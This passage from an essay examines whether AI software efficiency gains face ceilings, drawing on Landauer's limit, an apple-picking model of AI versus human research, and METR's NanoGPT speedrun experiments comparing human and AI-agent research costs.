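Physics sets another limit, a minimum energy for computation. *Background Theories & Constraints*, a list of principles for checking AI forecasts, begins with Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 3,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, roughly like the chips above, uses about 3 × 10^(−13) joules per operation, 100 million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. The limit is still too far away to affect estimates of β today, and more ordinary problems, such as moving data around the chip, are likely to matter first.

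Software on a fixed stock of chips has a ceiling, because the chips can run only a finite number of different programs and one of them must be the best. As software approaches that program, its rate of improvement has to fall, and so does r. But we don't know where the ceiling is, and the argument holds whether the best program is ten times or a trillion times as efficient as today's.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, defines software broadly to include training algorithms, enhancements made after training, and ways to use compute while a model is running. Under this definition, a limit on pretraining alone need not stop progress if developers can get the same capabilities another way.

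Nobody has proved a lower bound on the compute needed to train a language model, as has been done for matrix multiplication. METR (2026) takes the 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 as a reassuring sign that many more savings remain. That seems too optimistic, because the gain measures only how much software has already improved. As with the kernel scores, past improvement can be almost unrelated to how much improvement is still possible.

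### Apples out of reach

Progress can also level off because of who is doing the research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while AI agents can reach only the lower ones. If h is the share within the agents' reach, then

share of apples left = h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

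where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and p and q are the rates at which each finds apples. In the table, agents can reach half the apples and find them five times as fast as people do (h = 0.5, p = 0.1, q = 0.5).

| Budget | Apples left if only people pick | Apples left if only agents pick |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 68% |
| 5 | 61% | 54% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 50% |

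Agents lead until the budget reaches about 6.6, and people lead above that. When spending on agents doubles from 5 to 10, they pick only another 4 percent of the apples, so running an agent twice is not worth twice as much as running it once. The best plan is to pay agents first and switch to people once another dollar buys the same improvement from either, at about 2.8 here.

If the apples left stand for the compute a task still requires, this formula describes a job with two steps. Agents can eliminate the compute represented by the lower apples but not the upper ones, so when h is one half, they can at most double efficiency. More capable agents can reach higher apples, so Cunningham and Shetty expect each generation to bring a jump in progress that soon ends.

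The model also shows how a bounded and an unbounded measure can describe the same research. In it, people always pick the same share of the apples that are left, so their productivity is constant in the gap unit. Cunningham and Shetty connect this with the Jones law by defining technology as

A = [ln(1 ÷ share of apples left)]^(1/β)

The number of apples is limited, but A can rise without limit. So human research follows the Jones law when we measure its output by A, but has a ceiling when we count the apples picked.

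The evidence for the model is mostly anecdotal. In one example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an agent for about two days, and it tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute about a week of professional work to an optimization problem before stalling, though elsewhere in the essay they say about a month. The model also leaves out human discoveries that create new easy improvements ("low apples"), which would let stalled agents make progress again without becoming more capable.

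### The price of a 1 percent improvement

In July 2026, METR tried to measure both curves on a real problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

To find out what this cost, METR interviewed two contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8 percent, or 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58 percent because they were too low for the six records METR could check. Overall, each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

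The work needed for a 1 percent gain stayed roughly constant while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Efficiency had doubled, so β is about zero. If β can't be negative, this would mean that the speedrun was far from any ceiling, since at half the ceiling the extra term alone would add 1 to β.

The evidence consists of two people's memories and a language model's guesses, and it is too weak to support much of a conclusion. It can't rule out that the hours needed per percent rose by 40 percent over the doubling, which would make β about 0.5. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model guessed about 7. METR doubts that the hours per percent would stay constant over a wider range.

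The earlier history shows how an estimate of β can go wrong even without a ceiling. Before about the nineteenth record, each 1 percent cost only around $200. METR attributes the low cost to contestants borrowing techniques that other people had already developed, at a cost that doesn't appear in the contest's records. The jump from $200 to $2,500 therefore reflects who paid for the research more than how hard it was.

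METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the 78th record, which stood at 85.56 seconds. It compared them by their *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up when METR reran their programs. The two best models did better:

| Model | Improvement | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
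|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |

The agents made most of their progress early and then slowed, as the apple-picking model predicts. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the two models' gains. Experiments used 70 to 90 percent of most budgets, and METR thinks a better setup would have made the experiments cheaper without raising the final gain much.

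The agents ran out of improvements they could find while the training program still had room to improve. By July, other contributors had pushed the record below anything the agents reached. An observer who saw only the agents' curves might have wrongly concluded that the program was almost perfect.

### New methods, new ceilings

The Roots of Progress gives the standard reply to worries about ceilings, which is that each technology follows an S-curve, but new ones keep starting, and the sum of many S-curves can be exponential. It argues that hard limits look close only if we consider just today's technologies, and that they are infinitely far away for almost all practical purposes.

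Whether the sum is exponential depends on how high each new curve rises. If a new method arrives every five years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, efficiency grows by an average of 58 percent a year, even though each method stalls. If each new method adds the same amount instead, growth is linear. The reply therefore relies on the assumption that the ceiling rises by the same ratio each time, which is similar to the assumption of equal percentage steps in quality-ladder models.

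The effect of a limit also depends on whether new methods can replace old ones. Cars can take over when horses reach their limit, and across a whole economy, growth in one product can make up for stagnation in another. But if a job needs every one of its steps, a new method for one step can't make up for stalled progress in another. The argument that new methods can overcome old limits is much stronger for the economy than for software on a fixed stock of chips, where new hardware can't raise the limit.

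Software engineers still find new ways to improve performance. The 3.7 percent limit on the attention kernel assumes a fixed amount of arithmetic. In a related kind of attention, where later tokens don't affect earlier ones, Stashuk and colleagues skipped blocks of calculations they knew would give zero. This removed 10 percent of the matrix operations for inputs of 1,024 tokens, but only 3 percent for inputs of 4,096.

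### Seeing a ceiling early

Researchers can use data on effort to estimate a ceiling that nobody has calculated. If each unit of effort closes a constant share of the remaining gap to the ceiling, absolute gains fall in a straight line as the level rises. The kernel team gained 25 points from a level of 50 and 12.5 points from a level of 75. A line through those points reaches zero at 100, the true peak. The estimate is fragile, because if the second gain had been 15 points, the line would have reached zero at 112.5. A reliable estimate therefore needs many observations and accurate records of effort, including failed attempts. The NanoGPT contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and almost none of that work appears in the code they submitted.

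The size of individual improvements also helps distinguish a Pareto tail from a ceiling. With a Pareto tail, improvements become rarer but not smaller in percentage terms, whereas near a ceiling they have to become smaller. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the largest early records cut training time by about 20 to 30 percent, while none since early 2025 has cut it by more than 8 percent. This drop doesn't necessarily indicate a ceiling, because many of the large early gains came from borrowed techniques, and the average improvement has stayed about the same size within the later period.

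For a system with many parts, developers could record each part's share of the total cost and how close each part is to its own limit. A rising share for a part that nobody can improve is a warning, even while total efficiency is still growing quickly. It also helps to compare where people and several kinds of agent stall when they search for improvements. If they all stall at the same level, the technology is probably near its limit. Otherwise, the limit is more likely in the searchers.

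Total efficiency alone gives little notice. Suppose AI software would become three times as efficient every year if it had no ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling, start to end of year | Efficiency gain in the year | Extra term in β at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% to 10% | 2.8x | 0.11 |
| 10% to 25% | 2.5x | 0.33 |
| 25% to 50% | 2x | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 1.5x | 3 |
| 75% to 90% | 1.2x | 9 |

Published estimates of the current yearly gain range from 1.5x to 10x, so outsiders could easily miss a drop from 2.8x to 2.5x. By the time the gain had fallen to 2x a year, software could improve by only one more doubling.
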